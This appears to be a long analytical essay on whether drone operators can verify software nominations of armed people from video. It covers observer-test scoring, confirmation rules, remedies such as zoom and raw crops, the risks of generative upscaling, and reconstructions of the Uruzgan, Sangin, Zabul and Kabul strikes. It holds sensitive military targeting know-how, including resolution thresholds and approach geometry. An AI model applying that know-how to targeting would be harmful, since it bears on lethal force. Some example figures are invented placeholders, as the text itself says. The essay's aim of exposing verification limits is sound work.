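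The answer "cannot tell" is still essential when testing confirming operators, because an operator who cannot tell from the picture decides by rule or habit. Counting these answers as wrong would also treat refusing to confirm a target as equal to confirming an attack on a farmer.

A tester can let observers answer "cannot tell" and still check whether they saw anything useful by asking for a best guess each time. Suppose observers give that answer 200 times on a question with two possible answers. If about 100 of their guesses are right, the picture probably contained nothing they could use. If 140 are right, they were picking up information they didn't trust, and training might help them use it.

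### Correcting for lucky guesses

If observers have to choose an answer every time, some of their right answers are luck. Boettcher and colleagues remove the luck with this formula:

corrected score = (P − chance) / (expert − chance)

P is the share of answers that were right, "chance" is the share that guessing would get right, and "expert" is the highest average that trained groups reach on clear pictures. The Army sets "expert" at 0.9 because trained groups still get about one answer in ten wrong. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs report that some individuals score 100%, and they don't know whether soldiers make as many mistakes in the field.

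A corrected score of 50% means that observers can make out the answer in only half the clips and guess in the rest. Out of 100 clips, they can make out the answer in 50 and get 45 of those (90%) right, losing 5 to mistakes. Guessing in a two-way choice is right 50% of the time, so they get 25 of the other 50 right. Their uncorrected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 70%.

The same corrected score corresponds to a lower raw score when there are more answers to choose from:

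| Possible answers | Right by guessing | Raw score when the corrected score is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 33% | 62% |
| 9 | 11% | 51% |
| 12 | 8% | 49% |

Bijl and colleagues leave out the 0.9 ceiling and correct a twelve-way test only for guessing, so a corrected score of 50% equals a raw score of 54%. The ceiling matters more in a two-way test, where a raw score of 70% becomes 50% with the Army's ceiling but 40% without it. Using the ceiling makes sense for comparing cameras, because it removes mistakes that have nothing to do with the camera. A prediction of how many false nominations will get through has to include those mistakes, since operators will make them too.

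The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Boettcher and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval as the average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation between observers, divided by the square root of the number of observers. With 15 observers and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval is 5 points either way. In a test with two possible answers, each raw point becomes 2.5 corrected points, so a corrected score of 50% could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. With nine possible answers and the same spread, the corrected interval would be about 6 points either way. Testers may prefer nine answers for this reason, although the question an operator faces usually has only two.

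### What an average hides

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs explain the average in the Army's models with an example in which three observers each try to identify three vehicles. One observer gets all three right, another gets two and the last gets one. The group is right six times out of nine, so the model's probability would be 67%. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that accurate predictions need ten to twenty observers and a set of similar targets, so the 67% can't be used to forecast how one operator will do on one night.

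Observers can differ widely. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1969 study of letters and numbers on a television screen in which individual scores ran from 50% to 97%. Bijl and colleagues note that the amount of detail observers need often follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people need far more than the typical person. They average the logarithms to keep those few from dominating the result.

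Nobody seems to have a good way of predicting which operators will do well. Researchers list training, experience, motivation and pressure as factors. When a researcher named Miller asked soldiers in 1994 which factors mattered and later repeated the questions, the two sets of answers differed significantly. The only dependable way to learn how well an operator sees is to test that operator.

These differences make the feed limit hard to estimate. The group average may be too low, because better observers might see more in the same picture. But the best individual score is too high, because it is partly due to luck. If 15 equally able observers each have a 70% chance of being right on each of 50 clips, the best will typically score about 81%. A fairer method is to choose the best observers by their scores on half of the clips, then estimate the limit using only their scores on the other half.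 If they still clearly beat the average, the limit is higher than the average, and it may be worth finding out what they look for.

### From a score to the errors that get through

Suppose software nominates 1,000 people as armed, but 100 of them are holding tools, an error that a camera could show. Suppose also that the feed is clear enough to tell a tool from a weapon in 44% of cases. This is the probability that the TTP calculation gave for the daylight camera in the nine-person task. That task was different, so 44% is a placeholder until the team has its own figure.

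Under a lenient confirmation rule, operators confirm every nomination unless they see something that contradicts it, while under a strict rule they confirm only when they can identify a weapon.

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| False nominations confirmed (of 100) | 56 | 0 |
| True nominations refused (of 900) | 0 | 504 |
| Nominations confirmed in total | 956 | 396 |

The operators in both columns are equally careful and look at the same pictures. Under the lenient rule, they catch 44 false nominations and can't catch the other 56, however diligent they are. In 560 of the 1,000 cases, the picture contains no evidence either way, and they confirm because the software prompted them to. Under the strict rule, they stop every false nomination in this idealised case, but they also reject more than half of the true ones, which a commander may not accept for long.

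With the example's thermal camera, operators could settle 14% of cases by day and 8% at night. Under the lenient rule, they would therefore approve 86 of the 100 false nominations by day and 92 at night. Under the strict rule, they would refuse 774 of the 900 true ones by day and 828 at night. Adding another attentive operator watching the same feed would change none of these numbers, because the feed lacks the detail both would need.

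Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge this work. Operators who follow the lenient rule make the right decision in 944 cases out of 1,000, even though they miss more than half of the errors. An operator who confirms every nomination without looking at the screen is right in 900. The strict rule is the safest for people holding spades, but operators who follow it are scored as right in only 496. A unit that grades its operators on accuracy therefore encourages them to confirm when they can't tell.

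### When the picture is neither clear nor useless

The calculation assumes that the feed either settles a case completely or reveals nothing, and that observers never make mistakes in the settled cases. If they instead made mistakes at the Army's one-in-ten rate, operators following the lenient rule would catch about 40 false nominations instead of 44, and would wrongly refuse about 40 true ones. Under the strict rule, they would approve about 4 false nominations.

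Real pictures also leave people with degrees of doubt. An object may look somewhat like a rifle, and the operator has to decide how rifle-like is enough. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, describes this with two overlapping bell curves, one for the impressions that rifles make and one for those that tools make. The operator confirms everything above a chosen cut-off. In the table, the curves have equal width and overlap so that a balanced cut-off gives 72% correct answers. Observers would get the same score on an even mix of rifles and tools if they settled 44% of cases and guessed the rest.

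| Operator's cut-off | False nominations confirmed (of 100) | True nominations refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 88 | 9 |
| Lenient | 56 | 85 |
| Balanced | 28 | 252 |
| Strict | 9 | 504 |
| Very strict | 1 | 789 |

These results are worse than in the all-or-nothing version, whether the operator refuses few nominations or many. An operator who lets through only 56 false nominations now refuses 85 true ones, and one who refuses 504 true nominations still lets through 9 false ones. An operator who almost never refuses a true nomination catches only 12 of the 100 false ones.

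Whatever the shape of the curves, a simple limit applies. On a test with equal numbers of rifles and tools, the score is the average of two shares: the tools that observers reject and the rifles that they confirm. If S is the best score that anyone can reach from the feed by any way of answering, then:

share of false nominations caught − share of true nominations refused ≤ 2S − 1

With S at 72%, the share of false nominations an operator refuses can exceed the share of true ones refused by at most 44 percentage points. To catch 90 of the 100 false nominations, the operator must therefore refuse at least 46% of the true ones, or 414 people who really were armed. This limit holds without the all-or-nothing assumption, but only as an average over many cases and only if the test clips resemble the real nominations.

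A team that has offered "cannot tell" can skip the theory and read the rates off its own results. In this invented example, observers gave 200 answers about rifles and 200 about tools:

| Object in the clip | "Rifle" | "Tool" | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Tool | 16 | 72 | 112 |

Under the lenient rule, operators confirm unless they see a tool, so they would confirm 128 of the 200 tools, or 64%, and refuse 5% of the rifles. Of the 1,000 nominations, they would confirm 64 false ones and refuse 45 true ones. Under the strict rule, they would confirm 8 false nominations and refuse 450 true ones. A single percentage for the whole test would not show that the observers recognised tools less often than rifles here. That might well happen if a rifle has a distinctive outline and a spade handle is just a dark line.

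When such a table shows a zero, the true error rate may still be above zero. If observers mistake none of 100 tools for a rifle, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### How a test can flatter a feed

A manufacturer or programme office usually wants a good result, and some choices that seem merely convenient can produce one. The table compares how many of the 100 false nominations would appear to get through under the lenient rule with how many actually would. It uses the all-or-nothing calculation and figures from the shared example, some of which are invented.

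| Fault in the test | Seem to get through | Really get through |
|---|---|---|
| Observers watch the original video, not the transmitted one | 56 | 71 |
| The clips show rifles and empty hands, but the software's errors are spades | 10 | 90 |
| The team films from 2,000 m, but operators work at 4,000 m | 26 | 56 |
| Observers must choose an answer, and readers take the raw 72% as the share identified | 28 | 56 |

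The first row assumes that compression lowers the share of settled cases from 44% to 29%, as in the earlier example of added blur. It's easy to make the mistake of testing observers on uncompressed pictures, because the original files are at hand and the transmitted ones take work to obtain. Such a test would have missed the loss of recognition that *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance* reports.

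The choice of alternatives worsens the results in this table more than any other factor. The table reuses the earlier scores of 95% against empty hands and 55% against spades.

The faults can also combine. In a test that used original video from 2,000 m, with empty hands as the alternative, observers might score nearly perfectly on identification even if the feed is close to useless for the operator's actual task.

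### What the team should record

Other people can only check a claimed feed limit if the team records enough to repeat the test. At a minimum they need:

- the exact question, the possible answers, and how many clips showed each object
- the camera, field of view, distances, viewing angles, light and weather
- the encoder, bit rate, frame rate and packet loss, and whether observers saw the video before or after transmission
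- the screen and the viewing distance, which Bijl and colleagues say can significantly affect results without showing up in the statistical error
- the number of observers, their experience and training scores, and who was left out and why
- the time limit, the rules on replaying clips, and the instructions about doubtful cases
- the raw answers for each object and each observer, with "cannot tell" kept separate from wrong answers
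- the correction for guessing, including whether it used the 0.9 ceiling

The confirmation rule belongs there as well, although it is not part of the test. Without it, nobody can calculate from the scores how many false nominations operators would confirm. If a unit has no written rule for cases in which the operator cannot tell, each operator will apply their own, and the number will depend on who is on shift.

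## Getting the operator a better picture

If an observer test shows that operators can't settle most nominations, they need a better picture or other evidence. The software may already have a better picture, because on board the drone it works from uncompressed frames and may also use sensors whose output the operator never sees. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition*, a review of ten years of US Army research, describe systems in which software marks an object, sometimes using radar or another sensor that produces no picture, and a person then confirms the mark. A radar reading may be good evidence, but the operator can't check it by watching video.

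### Where software recognises more than people do

Software can also get more information from the same pixels. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) measured this with faces in *Peepers & Pixels*. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of police photographs, with 15 seconds per pair to judge whether both showed the same man. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until only 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils, then enlarged it again. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, judged the same pairs.

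| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | Software correct | People's average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | 64% | 98% | 79% |
| 15 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| 10 | 51% | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 36% | 27% | 71% |

At 10 pixels, the software got 61 of 64 pairs right, while people did no better than if they had guessed. A person asked to confirm the software's matches at that size would add nothing. The people didn't seem to notice how badly they were doing, since their certainty hardly fell, and they answered faster on the worst pictures than on the best ones. (Scores could drop below 50% because the researchers had picked misleading pairs and apparently counted "unsure" as wrong.)

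Training may not make up for a poor picture. Merino and colleagues cite an experiment in which 17 forensic experts compared faces from surveillance cameras with studio photographs. The experts were right 94–99% of the time on the best pictures and 45–54% on the worst.

These figures are for faces, so the 10-pixel limit doesn't apply to rifles or clothing. In the shared example, the person's pupils are about 6 cm apart, which spans little more than half a pixel in the daylight image. The drone would have to come within about 230 m to put 10 pixels between the pupils.

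Software's advantage on a test can also disappear in the field. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) examines software for search drones that share a narrow radio link and in whose images a missing person is only a few pixels. In one comparison, the share of people found fell from 32.7% to 12.3% when the test used recordings kept out of the training data, at the same target rate of false alarms. A standard detector with thresholds tuned at one location produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended false alarms at new locations.

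People can easily spot some of the mistakes that software makes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) shows a detector losing a drone after the thermal image's contrast shifted, although the drone was still visible. In other frames, a detector mistook characters in the on-screen display for drones.

Older software needed a person's help even more. In the tests that Ratches and colleagues reviewed in 1997, people and software detected about the same share of vehicles, but the software raised roughly 35 times as many false alarms. With eight types of vehicle to choose from, people identified the right one 59% of the time on average and the software 29%. People and software also confused different types of vehicle, possibly because they relied on different features. That is a good reason to have a person check the software's results, provided that the person can see enough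 to judge independently.

### Nominations too small for a person to check

Suppose the software can pick out an armed person from a few pixels, but the operator sees only a smudge in a box. The operator's failure to see a rifle is then no evidence that the software is wrong. If the operator confirms the nomination anyway, that doesn't verify it, because the outcome depends on the confirmation rule and not on anything in the picture.

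A nomination of this kind is still a useful reason to look more closely. Designers could enforce this by withholding the "confirm" button until each pixel covers a small enough width at the target to answer the operator's question. For a rifle, the earlier estimate was 2.5 cm per pixel. The example's daylight camera would reach that at about 920 m with its 2.0° view, or about 3,700 m when zoomed in to 0.5°. The thermal camera would need to be within about 460 m. Pixel width is only a minimum requirement, so a team should set the limit from its own observer tests.

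### What each remedy gains and costs

The table shows estimates of how much some remedies would raise the chance of correctly naming the type of person in the nine-person test. The estimates use the earlier TTP calculation with the provisional thresholds for daytime video, so they are useful for comparing remedies but are not forecasts.

| Remedy | Chance before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
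| Switch from the thermal to the daylight camera | 14% → 44% | Works only in good light |
| Zoom the daylight camera in to 0.5° | 44% → 95% | Loses most of the surroundings |
| Halve the distance at the same viewing angle | 44% → 74% | Takes time and exposes the drone |
| Send uncompressed pictures of the box | 29% → 44% | Takes capacity from the rest of the video |
| Add a second, independent view | 44% → 69% at best | Needs another drone or more time |
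| Combine several thermal frames | 14% → 18–24% | Needs processing on board and suitable movement |

Zooming in is usually the best first step, since it takes seconds and has the largest effect. The 95% figure depends on the lens and the air allowing detail that fine. Over hot ground, shimmering air may blur that detail, and then only moving the camera closer will help.

Flying closer improves the picture only if the drone also descends. Suppose the drone is 2,000 m above the ground and 4,000 m from the person in a straight line, so its camera points 30° below the horizontal. If it flies on at the same height until that distance has halved, it is directly overhead. Each pixel then covers half the width, but only the person's head and shoulders are visible. By the earlier estimate of body size from different angles, the person spans 6.8 pixels before the move and 6.3 after it.

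Descending along the line of sight avoids this. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 40 seconds to cover 2,000 m, and people on the ground become more likely to hear it or shoot at it as it gets closer. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, Ranjan and Bhattacharyya, 2026) reports that its software detected people almost without fail from altitudes of 16 to 25 m. Flying that low may be acceptable for a small, cheap drone, but detecting a person is much easier than identifying what the person is carrying.

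A second angle helps most when the person's body hides the object or the object points at the camera. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which the rate of correct identification for the same aircraft changed significantly with viewing angle. A single drone flying at 50 metres per second needs about two minutes to fly a quarter of a circle around a person 4,000 metres away. A second drone can provide the other angle without that delay, but it may be needed elsewhere.

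If an operator could settle 44% of cases from each of two views, and the results were independent, the operator could settle 69% of cases from at least one of them. Two views share some problems, such as haze or a tool that looks like a rifle from every side, so the true figure would lie between 44% and 69%.

Adding another band can also help, because a thermal picture may show a person whom the daylight camera misses in shadow. SPIE's *Infrared Imaging Systems* (2008), a set of conference abstracts, includes work on goggles that combine thermal and image-intensifier pictures. The researchers looked for measures of picture quality that match how well people perform, so that designers can choose the best way to combine the pictures for a given task.

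Waiting requires no extra equipment, but the person may walk away or the drone may run short of fuel. It helps only if the scene changes. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, Army modellers have traditionally assumed that a moving target needs two thirds as many cycles as a still one.

### Sending the original pixels

Sending the original pixels from inside the nomination box is the most direct way to show the operator the image the software analyzed. A single frame would give the operator only a still, but the link can carry a short sequence. A box of 64 by 64 pixels covers an area 7 m wide at 4,000 m. At 12 bits per pixel and ten frames a second, it needs 0.49 Mbit/s, about a sixth of the example link's capacity. That would leave about 0.09 bits per pixel for the rest of the video, down from 0.11.

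This removes only the losses from compression. The 29% in the table comes from the earlier invented case. The real gain might be slight if the camera is steady and the target is small.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* tested a similar scheme with software instead of an operator. For each frame, the drone sent its 16 most promising crops, totaling 154 kilobytes, to the ground, where a second model scored them again. The share of people found rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. With nothing else using the example's link, all 16 crops would take 0.4 seconds to arrive. The operator could receive just the crop showing the nominated person in less than 0.03 seconds.

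### A second observer

A second person watching the same feed can catch mistakes caused by fatigue or carelessness. Merino and colleagues cite several studies of face matching in which combined judgements were significantly more accurate than individual ones. But a second observer can't overcome the limits of the feed. If nothing in the feed distinguishes a spade from a rifle, two observers who guess will agree half the time. If both follow the lenient rule, they will agree nearly every time, which can look like corroboration.

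A second observer helps more when watching a different feed, such as one from another drone. Each observer should answer before hearing the other's answer or the software's, because otherwise they can repeat the same mistake.

### Combining several frames

Software can also improve a picture after the camera has recorded it. Some methods recover detail already in the recorded frames, while others add likely detail that the frames lack. Engineers call both "super-resolution", so a buyer has to ask which kind a product uses.

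Multi-frame super-resolution recovers recorded information by using small movements that shift the scene by a fraction of a pixel between frames. Suppose a row of ground has a brightness of 100, except for a strip half a pixel wide with a brightness of 80. In one frame, two neighbouring pixels record 100 and 90. The strip is in the darker pixel, but that pixel's value doesn't show which half. In the next frame, the grid has shifted by half a pixel, and the pixel straddling the two earlier ones also records 90. The two darkened pixels overlap by half a pixel, so the software can place the strip in that overlap.

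According to Tech Briefs, one method needs only four frames to double the resolution in each direction, and the camera's natural jitter can supply the movement between frames. *Characteristics of infrared imaging systems that benefit from superresolution reconstruction* (2007) explains that the gain depends on the size of the lens's blur spot relative to the detector's pixels. If the lens spreads each point across several pixels, finer sampling adds little detail.

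*IR system field performance with superresolution* (Fanning, Miller and colleagues, 2007) tested observers on stills and video clips of the Army's standard set of eight military vehicles, taken with a prototype long-wave thermal camera and shown with and without processing. With Lockheed Martin's XR software, which combines super-resolution with other processing, observers could identify half the vehicles from about 19% farther away, and 70% of them from about 34% farther away. For a different camera with coarser sampling, the Army's model predicted a 45% gain. *Super-resolution reconstruction and local area processing* (Holst, Cloud and colleagues, 2007) put the greatest possible gain at 52%.

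If the 19% gain applied to people, the chance of success with the example's thermal camera would be 50% at about 1,500 m instead of 1,300 m. At 4,000 m, the chance would rise from 14% to 18%, or to 24% with the full 52% gain.

The gains may be smaller than this in the operator's task. Frame combination fell short of predictions in Beintema and colleagues' test of two-handed objects. A walking person is also harder to line up across frames than a rigid vehicle, because the arms and legs move separately. The software should run on board, before the video is encoded, because the method depends on slight differences between frames that an encoder tends to remove.

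### Contrast and sharpening

Adjusting the contrast can reveal detail that the camera recorded but the display doesn't show. Holst and colleagues explain that modern thermal cameras record 12 bits or more per pixel, while a display typically shows 8. A 12-bit image has 4,096 grey levels and an 8-bit display has 256, so each displayed grey covers 16 recorded ones. If a rifle differs from a jacket by ten levels, both may appear as the same grey. Local processing rescales the greys in each part of the picture separately, which can make the rifle visible.

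The effect on observers is less certain. In *Evaluating the effect of infrared image enhancement on human target detection performance* (1999), Aviram and Rotman tested smoothing, contrast enhancement and edge enhancement on thermal pictures and found that the results depended systematically on the method. In a 2008 experiment summarised in the SPIE collection, Army researchers compared plain thermal pictures of the eight vehicles with versions enhanced by several contrast methods. Sjaardema and colleagues report that the added contrast did not significantly raise the probability of recognition.

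The researchers suspected that the observers couldn't make out certain critical features at any contrast. They had also chosen vehicles that already stood out well, so added contrast could help less than it would in a washed-out picture. But the scenes also favored enhancement in one way, because they contained little clutter, which enhancement strengthens along with the target. The Army's model had predicted that any increase in target contrast would improve performance, even if the processing turned parts of the vehicle solid white, so the researchers had to correct it by adding a blur term for each method.

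A contrast adjustment is therefore worth trying, because it is quick and can reveal hidden greys, but operators shouldn't expect it to make up for missing pixels. Sharpening helped observers considerably with the blurred vehicle pictures described earlier, but it also strengthens noise. It may still be worthwhile, because in a 1981 study cited by Sjaardema and colleagues, Air Force photo-interpreters minded added noise in a blurry picture much less than added blur in a noisy one.

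In another experiment in the SPIE collection, people identified targets better from silhouettes than from complete images when the pictures were badly degraded. But in a live system, software would have to draw the silhouette, and if it drew the edge in the wrong place, the operator would be judging the target by an incorrect shape.

### Detail that the camera never recorded

Generative upscaling enlarges a picture by adding detail learned from other pictures. A single pixel isn't enough to determine that detail. Suppose a rifle 5 cm thick crosses one of the example's 10.9 cm daylight pixels, and the rifle has a brightness of 80 and the ground 100. The pixel records about 91. A spade handle 3.5 cm thick with a brightness of 71 also gives about 91. If the surrounding pixels match as well, which object the software draws depends on its training data, and software trained mostly on pictures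 of soldiers may draw the rifle.

A generated picture can match every recorded pixel and still be wrong. In 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, which turns a pixelated face into a sharp portrait that, when shrunk to the original size, has nearly the same pixels. When users gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a portrait of a white man.

Learned codecs, which use neural networks to compress video, can create the same problem before the picture reaches the ground. In some, a generative decoder takes a short description of the frame and draws a realistic picture to fit it. When H.264 runs short of data, the picture usually turns blurry or blocky, so the operator can tell that detail is missing, but a generative decoder can replace the missing detail with something crisp. Older compression has done this too. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel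 discovered that some Xerox scanners had changed digits, such as 6 to 8, because their compression reused patches that looked alike.

No public test appears to have measured how often generative upscaling or learned codecs make tools look like weapons in aerial video. The risk is greatest under the strict rule, which stopped all 100 false nominations in the earlier calculation. If upscaling made ten of the people holding tools convincingly appear to hold rifles, careful operators would confirm all ten.

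A team that uses generative processing should therefore keep it out of the confirmation decision until the team has tested observers on processed clips of tools as well as weapons. The operator can check an upscaled image against the original frame, but a learned codec may leave no faithful picture on the ground to check against, so the operator needs the original pixels from the drone.

### When no remedy is available

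When the drone can't come closer, the link is weak and nobody can send a second camera, the operator can refuse the nomination. Refusing whenever the picture is unclear means letting many armed people go, which may put others in danger. A commander can reduce that danger by treating the refusal as provisional and looking again when conditions improve.

Otherwise, the commander can base the decision on other evidence that overcomes the doubt about the person's status, such as intercepted calls or a report from someone on the ground. The software should not have already used that evidence.

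In that case, the record should show that the video did not confirm the nomination, list the evidence the commander relied on, and include the frames as they appeared on the operator's screen. A system that offers only "confirm" and "reject" can't record this, so it needs a separate entry for approval on other evidence.

The difference would be large under the lenient rule. In the earlier calculation, a log that allowed only two entries would record 956 human confirmations, although the picture supported only 396 of them. One in ten of the other 560 people was holding a tool, the same error rate as before anyone looked at the video.

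## Reconstructing what operators could see in past strikes

Inquiries into past strikes help check these calculations because investigators later worked out who the people on the screen were. In every case below, people chose the target, and none of the published accounts mentions a nomination by software. As of October 2026, no public inquiry appears to have reconstructed a strike in which an operator confirmed a machine's nomination on video. The cases are still relevant because the crews had to answer the same questions from the same kinds of video, but they can't show how a box and a label on the screen would have changed the crews' answers.

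### A method for reconstruction

1. Obtain the video as it reached the operator, along with the radio and chat records and their times.
2. Establish the distance, the band and the field of view at the moment of each decision.
3. Work out how much ground each pixel covered, and so how many pixels each person spanned. If the distance is missing, an object of known size will do. A car 4.5 m long that spans 45 pixels gives 10 cm per pixel.
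4. List everything that anyone claimed to see, word for word.
5. Compare each claim with the thresholds for that task and band, and show the clip to observers who don't know how the case ended.
6. Separate what the feed could not show from what was visible but misread or disregarded, and from what somebody else knew but did not pass on.

The public often sees a different picture from the one the crew had. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes killed seven people working with the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Israeli investigators showed foreign officials an edited clip of about five minutes, which the officials found grainy. Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin, who reviewed the Israeli response for Australia, later watched 90 minutes of unedited footage. He confirms in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) that the drone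 operators had better video than the clip, which he thinks editing and transmission had probably degraded.

Released footage can also be better than the video the crew saw. A recording saved on the drone doesn't lose quality over the video link, and anyone studying it can pause, enlarge and replay it. Enlarging adds pixels but no detail, so a pixel count from a published clip can be too high.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

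On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked two SUVs and a pickup truck in central Afghanistan, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12 (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010). Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian (Derek Gregory, *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Geographical Imaginations). A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 aircraft and a special operations unit on the ground nearby had been tracking the vehicles for more than four hours (Los Angeles Times, *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, 2011).

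The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* puts the drone nearly three miles, or about 4,800 m, above the hills. If its camera pointed 45° downwards, the vehicles were about 6,800 m away. The field of view changed as the crew zoomed, so the table gives a range. The table assumes that distance and angle, a picture 640 pixels wide, and typical heights of 1.75 m for an adult, 1.6 m for a 14-year-old and 1.1 m for a 5-year-old. It also assumes no blur or compression, so the real pictures probably showed less detail than the table suggests.

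| Field of view | Ground across the picture | Pixel width | Adult's height | 14-year-old's | 5-year-old's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0° | 237 m | 37 cm | 3 pixels | 3 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 1.0° | 119 m | 19 cm | 7 pixels | 6 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 0.5° | 59 m | 9.3 cm | 13 pixels | 12 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 0.25° | 30 m | 4.6 cm | 27 pixels | 24 pixels | 17 pixels |

In the narrower views, an operator might recognise a small child standing next to an adult, but not a teenager. Adomeit's tests suggest that thermal video needs pixels of about 4.8 cm to show whether a person is carrying anything. Only the narrowest view meets that, by a slim margin, and it covers too little ground to watch three vehicles and dozens of people. An operator who claimed to see rifles from this distance would have needed that view. An operator who claimed that there were no children would have had even less evidence,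 because a vehicle's roof hides the passengers.

Analysts did report children, but the Predator pilot and the Army captain who called in the attack disregarded their warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, an article about a later strike. (The article dates the attack to February 2009, apparently by mistake.) Army Major General Timothy McHale, who wrote the investigation report, concluded that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* quotes this finding and another, that the command posts failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

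The analysts' conclusions had to pass through several people. *Kill Chain*, a HuffPost extract from Andrew Cockburn's book, describes how one analyst in Florida watched the screen while another typed what they concluded. Screeners then sent the text by chat to a coordinator in Nevada, who sat with the drone crew. A typed word such as "children" does not show how long the figure was in view or how sure the analyst was, so it is easier to dismiss than the picture.

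The helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present. Thermal video would not have shown those colours, but the sun had been up for hours, so darkness no longer prevented the drone crew from using a daylight camera. *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), on the blog Dead Wild Roses, reposts part of the cockpit conversation from just after the attack, in which the crew identify women and children. When they try to judge one child's age, the camera operator says, "No way to tell from here," which was probably also true before the attack.

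Official findings concentrated on training, communication and decision-making, but critics wanted a broader explanation. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the incident to argue that better compliance with the law is not enough to protect civilians. Gregory argues in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* that the interpretation of the convoy as hostile grew stronger as the crew and the troops on the ground talked. He also notes that the screeners' commander doubled the staff in every position, but this did not widen their narrow view.

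### Two attacks on friendly troops

In April 2011, a missile from a Predator drone killed two Americans, Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, in the Upper Sangin Valley in southern Afghanistan. Insurgents had ambushed their platoon, and the drone was supporting it. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed the strike from a 381-page investigation by Marine Colonel Randy Newman.

The men and a comrade appeared as three fuzzy blobs in a poppy field on the pilot's small black-and-white screen, and he warned that they might be animals. Distinguishing a human from another animal is the lowest of the four levels in the Army's 2005 definitions, so he was far from being able to recognise a uniform. Then the heat of gunfire showed up as tiny white flashes. The flashes were good evidence that the figures were armed people, but the pilot took them as proof that they were the enemy.

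An analyst in Indiana noticed that the three were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. He first reported them as friendly, then withdrew the report and wrote that he could not tell who they were. A coordinator and a trainee in California thought the shots were going east, towards the Marines. They asked him to check again and did not tell the drone crew about his doubts.

The feed could evidently show the direction of fire, though not which side the men were on. When the pilot watched a replay, he saw that the shots went away from the road and could not understand how he had seen the opposite. A man lying flat is about 1.75 m long, or 8 pixels on the shared example's thermal camera at 22 cm per pixel, and an observer only has to see which end the flash is at. The pilot had reported the flashes at 8:41, and the Marines authorised the strike at 8:49, so there was time for a replay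 of a few seconds, which might have shown him the correct direction.

Newman put much of the blame on the platoon's lieutenant, who had lost track of his men and could have stopped the strike. He had reported his men on the road or within 50 yards of it, but some were more than 200 yards away. Newman also wanted the analysts to be more assertive. They replied that they were trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger unless they saw women and children or evidence of a possible war crime. The Marine battalion involved had also recently changed its procedures to stop analysts' comments from delaying strikes. A senior Marine officer called the decision "a rush to judgment", but another senior officer defended it because the troops seemed to need help urgently.

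A clearer example of a sensor that could not show the decisive fact is the B-1B bomber attack that killed five American soldiers and one Afghan in Zabul province on 9 June 2014. American troops wore infrared strobe lights so that aircraft would recognise them at night. FEDweek's *Poor communication, execution led to friendly fire incident* reports that the aircrew saw muzzle flashes and asked about strobes. The ground controllers answered "negative", according to the report, without realising that the bomber's targeting pod could not detect the strobes.

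The strobes did not show up in the pod's picture, however closely anyone looked. Night-vision goggles could detect them, but The Washington Times (2014) reported that the bomber's five-mile orbit had taken it beyond the goggles' range. The investigator, Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, faulted the team for not understanding its system's capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*. If the team had known the limits of its equipment, it would not have treated the lack of a visible strobe as evidence that the troops weren't friendly.

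### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked the American evacuation from Kabul, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the strike killed three men and seven children. One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

*Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (Green Left, 2023) reports that analysts had watched someone load a package into the car and wrongly concluded that it contained explosives. Video can show how big a package is and how carefully someone handles it, but even at a higher resolution it would not have shown what was inside.

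The camera recorded a child near the car two minutes before the strike. Air Force Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, acknowledged that the operators "missed it" and argued that the child had not been "100% obvious" at the time, according to TAG24's *Pentagon finds itself not guilty in Kabul drone strike*. He pointed out that his own team had the benefit of time. Latency can't explain the error, because a feed's delay and a missile's flight usually take only seconds. Said's finding does not show whether the child was too small to see in the video or was visible but overlooked.

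Investigators could run a blind test by mixing the clip with similar clips that contain no children and showing them to trained observers who have never heard of the case. If 4 of 20 observers notice the child when the clip plays once, and 18 do when they can replay it, the picture contained enough detail and the operators mainly lacked time or attention. If only 2 notice with unlimited replays, the picture was probably too poor. No such test of the Kabul video appears to be public.

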